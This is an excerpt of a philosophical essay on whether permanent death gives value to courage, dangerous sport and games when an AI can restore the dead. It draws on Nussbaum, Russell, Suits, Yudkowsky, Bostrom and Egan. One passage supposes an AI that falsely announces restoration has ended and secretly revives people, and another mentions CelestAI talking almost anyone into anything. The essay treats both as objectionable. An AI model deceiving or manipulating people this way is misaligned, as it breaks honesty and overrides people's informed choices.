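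Nussbaum herself had allowed for this reply in her earlier book *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), where she writes that courage needs "the risk of death or of serious damage" (quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*). Pereira and Timmerman (2020) note in their survey of the debate, *The (un)desirability of immortality*, that by 2013 she no longer strictly held that immortality would be bad for people.

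A wish-granting AI shortens Fischer's list of dangers, though. Prime Intellect can mend a disfigured face at once, and nobody in Cyberspace can go broke. A death jockey has little left to fear except pain, but most people would still call her brave if she badly wanted to avoid it and went ahead anyway.

Nussbaum also says that people pursue many activities so intensely because they know they can't choose them indefinitely many times. Aaron Smuts, another philosopher, similarly argues that immortals would risk nothing by putting things off. Pereira and Timmerman answer that some opportunities disappear even for immortals, such as the chance to be the first to do something. They also distinguish medical immortality, in which illness can't kill a person but an accident can, from true immortality, in which nothing can. A medically immortal person can never safely assume she will get another chance.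 Strictly speaking, Caroline is only medically immortal, since Prime Intellect admitted it might have failed to bring her back from rabies, but few of her neighbours can feel much urgency about that risk.

### Life and limb

J. S. Russell, a philosopher of sport, is more interested in what danger does for an athlete's sense of herself. His argument in *The Value of Dangerous Sport* (2005) runs roughly as follows:

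1. One important kind of self-realisation comes from confronting one's apparent limits and trying to get past them.
2. The fullest test of those limits involves body, will, emotions and judgement together, under a physical threat to things that have no price.
3. Dangerous sport provides such a test.
4. So dangerous sport can have a value that safe activities seldom match.

Russell, quoted in the online magazine Big Think, describes this as "challenging one's whole self at the limits of one's being." His examples are mountain climbing, boxing and bicycle stage racing. Boxers and cyclists occasionally die, but most expect injury at worst, so his argument seems to require a risk of serious harm, even if death is unlikely. It would still lose some force in Cyberspace, where a broken leg is a smaller loss because Prime Intellect will soon mend it.

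In *Remote Sport*, Howe (2008) argues that the value of risk in wilderness sport lies in self-knowledge. Risk enhances some kinds of experience, in her view, but isn't necessary. If Howe is right, restoration might even help people gain that knowledge. A climber can find the exact limit of her ability only by going past it, which may kill her on a dangerous route. If an AI restores her with her memory intact, she knows which move she couldn't make.

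She still won't know whether she would have tried that move with her life at stake. Knowing that has some value, and Russell could say it is the part worth knowing. But most people never find out what they would do with their lives at stake, and they still seem to know themselves.

*Virtuous connections along Russell's route* (Sailors, 2025) reviews five of Russell's articles for the values he finds in sport and how they may fit together. Its themes include self-affirmation, resilience and striving. Resilience and striving do not obviously require a permanent loss, and Timothy seems to show a good deal of both by going through his own course twenty-three times.

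### Acts without lasting consequences

Caroline's complaint that the sport is just a game suggests another argument for permanence:

1. An act is serious only if it has lasting consequences.
2. If an AI can undo everything, no act has lasting consequences.
3. So nothing that people do under such an AI is serious.

The second premise isn't true in any of these stories. Restoration doesn't give Timothy his reputation back, or make Zed remember her marriage. But someone could narrow the argument to acts whose worst result is a death that an AI will reverse, and then the argument would depend on the first premise.

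Yudkowsky discusses what makes an activity serious in his Fun Theory essays, which are about what people could still enjoy after technology had solved their problems. In *High Challenge* (2008), he imagines one programmer making a computer game harder while another writes software to help players through it. They could save effort by making the game easier from the start, but taken to its limit, this would reduce the game to a screen that says "YOU WIN" forever. He concludes that a long-term purpose has to be good to pursue, not just good to complete. He considers a race worth running if the other runners are real, you can really lose, and you use your own skill and willpower, but he doesn't require that anyone be in danger.

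For one reader who commented on *High Challenge*, a chance of losing isn't enough to make a game really fun. They have to actually fail, over and over, until they get good at it, which permanent death prevents because a player can fail only once.

Yudkowsky makes an exception for goals where only the result matters. Suppose someone has spent twenty years working on a cure for cancer, learning new skills and making friends, and then an alien superintelligence offers her one for thirty dollars. He says she should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs her enjoyment of the problem. By the same reasoning, nobody should keep death permanent just to make mountains dangerous for climbers if other people would also have to die.

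*Emotional Involvement* (2009) concedes that defeating an evil empire in a video game gives only a little of the triumph someone would feel on saving a real world. Ideally, it says, people's strongest feelings would be about things that matter to their lives, and other people are the most promising source of such feelings. *Serious Stories* (2009) accepts that a story in which nothing hurts is hardly a story, but it favors getting rid of the pain that crushes people and perhaps keeping some of the rest. It treats a broken friendship as serious enough for a story, and an AI can't mend a friendship by rebuilding a body.

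### A game in which nobody can get hurt

In *Border Guards*, Egan (1999) removes far more danger than Williams does. His characters have a machine called a jewel instead of a brain, with backups in several universes, so killing someone for good would take about as much effort as destroying a galaxy. They can also switch off their senses rather than feel an injury, so nobody can inflict physical pain on anybody else.

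The characters play a kind of football in which the ball is a wave of probability spread across the whole field. Players shape the wave by running through it, and a team scores if it gets more than half of the wave into the goal at once. Jamil, who has just come out of seven years of seclusion, helps his side get 49.8 per cent of it in. The wave rebounds, and the other side scores at the far end with 50.1 per cent. He sinks to his knees laughing, and notices that he both cares and doesn't care. He wouldn't enjoy the game if he were indifferent to the result, or if he agonised over every defeat.

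The best player is Margit, who is 7,594 years old and remembers permanent death. When she was a student, a murderer held her and her friend Grace captive for six months. They escaped, resolved to make such things impossible, and later did the physics that gave people new universes to live in. They used to laugh at the people they called tragedians, who said that an age without death would have no martyrs, saints or revolutionaries. Margit has two arguments against them.

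One argument is that a cause worth fighting and even dying for must also be worth winning. People fought against death and suffering for thousands of years, and most of us admire them for it, so a world in which they have won must be worth having. Margit admits that the loss of heroes is "a kind of loss", but she doubts that many great leaders would have condemned humanity to endless misery to keep heroism possible.

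Her other argument is that life would keep its value without death. People dread death because of what it ends. A worthless life would be no great loss, so life must already have value before death threatens it.

This works well for friendship or a swim in the river, but less well for rescues. A lifeguard's courage does get part of its value from the danger to the swimmer, and it would disappear with the danger. Margit could reply that the lifeguard was there for the sake of the swimmer, who would rather not be drowning.

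Grace is a more serious problem for Margit. Grace got everything she had hoped for, felt that whatever remained was trivial, and ended her own life. Margit believes Grace would have changed her mind if she had lived longer, but Egan doesn't settle whether Margit is right.

His people also still have things to lose. When they want a new life, they burn their houses and vanish without saying goodbye. Jamil weeps when he finds the ruins of the house of Chusok, his friend of ninety-six years. Margit calls these departures "little deaths" and insists that they aren't the same as real ones. Later, Jamil tells his friends what Margit has been through because he thinks she shouldn't bear it alone, though he fears she will see this as a betrayal. If that counts as courage, people can show it without facing death or pain.

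### Games and purposes in a solved world

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could drop it in by hand, but she accepts rules that forbid this because without them there would be no golf. This definition doesn't require danger. If games are worth playing for their own sake, as Suits thought, then people would still have something worthwhile to do after an AI had made them safe.

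A climber who could have taken a helicopter is playing a game in this sense. If she also refuses a stored copy of herself, she raises the stakes but doesn't add an obstacle, because the rock is as hard to climb as before. Suits allowed for deadly games, though. In one of his stories, two retired officers who cheat at everything else agree to fight to the death, and he argues that even this is a game because they must wait for the agreed starting time.

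He imagined a utopia in which machines supply everything and people have nothing left to do but play. He thought it the ideal of existence, but he expected some inhabitants to find a life of games hardly worth living. They might persuade themselves that handmade houses were better than machine-made ones, and that people therefore had to build them. Caroline, who types on a keyboard when she could simply speak, would be one of these inhabitants.

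Nick Bostrom takes up this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he asks what people would do if machines could do everything better, including looking after children and choosing presents. He thinks several kinds of purpose would survive. People could set themselves goals that include how they must be reached, as a climber does. They could also give each other purposes. If a woman wants her father to sing at her wedding, an AI could provide a much better singer, but that wouldn't be what she asked for. Traditions and promises can also require a particular person's effort.

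One could fairly object that a person can drop a purpose she set for herself whenever it becomes tiresome. The objection is weaker for the wedding, because the father can't release himself from his daughter's wish. If he loses his nerve, the wedding goes ahead without his song, and no AI can hold it again for the first time. He risks a permanent loss, although nothing threatens his life.

### Two climbs and a gate

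Three cases help separate permanence from the things that usually come with it. In the first, a climber attempts a hard route, and an AI will restore her if she falls to her death. In the second, she attempts the same route on the same day, but nobody will restore her. In the third, she walks through an unlocked gate with an even chance of dying permanently. She cannot change the odds, and there is nothing on the other side of the gate.

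| What makes it worthwhile | Climb with restoration | Climb without restoration | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nussbaum: courage | against pain and fear | against death as well | nerve, but for no purpose |
| Russell: a test of the whole self | all of her except her life | all of her | only her fear |
| Suits: a game | yes | yes | no, because there is no obstacle |
| *High Challenge*: real effort and a real chance of losing | both | both | a chance of losing, without effort |

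If she is the climber with forty years left, whose expected loss without restoration was 14.6 days, she loses an average of twenty years at the gate, or 500 times as much. Nobody defends the view that the gate is the best of the three, though it would be by far the best if permanent danger were valuable in itself. Aristotle would have called her rash rather than brave.

Permanence may still add something to the climb. Someone who favours it can say that it is worthless at the gate but valuable when combined with skill and a good reason for being there, just as salt is unpleasant by the spoonful but improves a soup. The relevant comparison is therefore between a climb where death is permanent and the same climb where it can be undone.

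Smuts offers a reason to prefer the climb without restoration. According to Pereira and Timmerman, he thinks that immortals could achieve things through mere diligence, which would leave them little to be proud of. An unskilled climber might have one chance in fifty of reaching the top on each attempt and never improve. If an AI keeps restoring her, she has about an 87 per cent chance of getting there at least once in a hundred attempts.

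But the climber's friends can count her attempts, and they will be more impressed by someone who got up at the first. People can still do that with restoration, but reaching the top no longer proves much unless one also knows how many attempts it took.

### Value or only intensity?

The climber who cannot be restored will probably be more frightened and more alert, and she may remember the day more vividly. It is harder to say whether she has also done something better, because fear and danger ordinarily occur together.

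A climber can be wrong about whether her death would be permanent. Suppose Anna believes an AI will restore her if she dies, but her stored copy has failed and nobody has noticed. Ruth believes she has no copy, but the AI has kept one. Both climb the route and come home safely. Anna has a pleasant morning, while Ruth is terrified and thinks hard about every move, even though only Anna risked permanent death.

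Only Anna was in danger of permanent death. If that danger by itself made a climb more valuable, her climb would be better than Ruth's, and it is hard to see why it would be. Ruth, however, was brave. Most people would also call a man brave if he ran into a burning house to save a child, not knowing the child was already outside. So courage seems to depend on what people believe they are risking. Permanent death helps because it allows people to believe they are risking their lives without being mistaken.

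An AI could produce the same belief by falsely telling everyone that restoration had stopped working. It could then secretly bring back anyone who died, in a place where their friends would never meet them. People would show as much courage and feel as much intensity as before, but no one would die permanently.

Most people would object to this, and Ruth may well feel cheated when she learns about her copy. Yudkowsky gives a reason to take her seriously in *High Challenge*. He says it can matter to someone whether the person he loves is real or a convincing chatbot, even if he would never find out, because he values more than his own state of mind. Ruth can care in the same way about whether she really staked her life.

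This makes permanence valuable to Ruth because of what she wants. It isn't as valuable to a friend who climbs for the view and would lose nothing by having a copy. For the friend, finality would add only intensity, and more intensity isn't always welcome, as the visitors to the Danish haunted house showed. So the case for permanence seems to depend on people already wanting it. This shows that those people aren't confused, but not that everyone else is missing something.

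### Should a society bring permanent death back?

People who think that life needs death usually live in a world that has it, so they may just be used to it. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check for this bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to have more of something is asked whether it would also be bad to have less. If they say yes, they should explain why the present amount happens to be about right. Most people who say that endless life would be worthless don't want people to die at forty, so they should explain what is special about eighty or ninety.

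A harder version of the question is whether, if permanent death adds value, a society that abolished it centuries ago should bring it back.

A society that wanted some danger to be permanent would first have to decide how much risk to accept. If every person had a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying permanently each year, the average life would last about a thousand years, and a city of a million people would lose about a thousand of them a year. The rest would have the finite lives that Nussbaum described and could be brave in her sense, but this exchange would probably be hard to justify to the families of those who died.

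A defender of permanence can say that abolishing death was a mistake but that restoring it now would be a worse one, because people have made plans and promises on the assumption that nobody will disappear. Someone may likewise regret that a town was built on a flood plain without wanting to knock it down. This position is consistent, but it is much weaker than the claim that life without death has no value. Its defender has to accept that once people are used to living without permanent death, bringing it back would take away more than it added.

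It also matters who would become mortal again. Rescuers can be heroes only if somebody needs rescuing, so a society that wanted more of them would have to endanger other people. Children would be no better candidates for mortality. In a 2007 paper, which Big Think also quotes, Russell argues that children should be allowed to take physical risks because the world is dangerous and they need to learn quickly how to deal with it. That reason would mostly disappear in a world that an AI had made safe, and what remained of it might justify only minor injuries.

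A society can still let volunteers who value finality refuse a stored copy, for one climb or for good, without anyone else having to die for it. This would give Ruth what she wants but wouldn't satisfy Caroline, who was happy on the empty Earth partly because she had no choice there. To be without a choice in Cyberspace, she would need Prime Intellect to hold her to an earlier decision and refuse all her later pleas for help.

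### What a person may choose and an AI may not impose

A volunteer still has other people to think about. *On the connection between sport and morality* reports Russell's belief that the moral values central to sport extend those of everyday life, so ordinary morality still applies to athletes when they compete. The paper challenges him using his own writings on play and dangerous sport. But even if sport does have separate values, a climber's children haven't agreed to take part. Egan's characters leave homes and friends they have had for a century, but by custom they never desert a lover or a young child. The same custom would suit climbers who have no copy of themselves.

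An AI that imposed permanent danger would destroy much of what is supposed to make danger worthwhile. Suits defines games as voluntary, so someone whom an AI drops on a cliff isn't playing one. She may discover her limits there, as Russell hopes, though she didn't set out to test them. Only Nussbaum's argument gives an AI much reason to impose danger, since people can show great courage in dangers they never chose. But an AI that acted on it would be sacrificing some people's lives to improve the characters of others.

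The AI could also be wrong about whether finality matters. If it restores someone who would rather have stayed dead, it harms her by overriding her wishes, but she can tell it so and they can discuss what to do next time. If it leaves someone dead who would have wanted to return, that person can't point out the mistake or receive an apology. An AI that isn't sure should therefore restore people unless they have clearly refused in advance.

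Imposing safety also has a drawback. Every time Ruth went climbing, an AI that never let anyone refuse a copy would take away something she has good reason to want. It could reasonably ask her to wait a month and repeat her refusal when she was sober and neither the AI nor anyone else was urging her on. CelestAI would find that last condition the hardest to meet, because it can talk almost anyone into almost anything.

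The AI would also need to know that she wants to climb and not to die. If she would be sorry to be saved from a fall, it should keep her copy and find out what is wrong.
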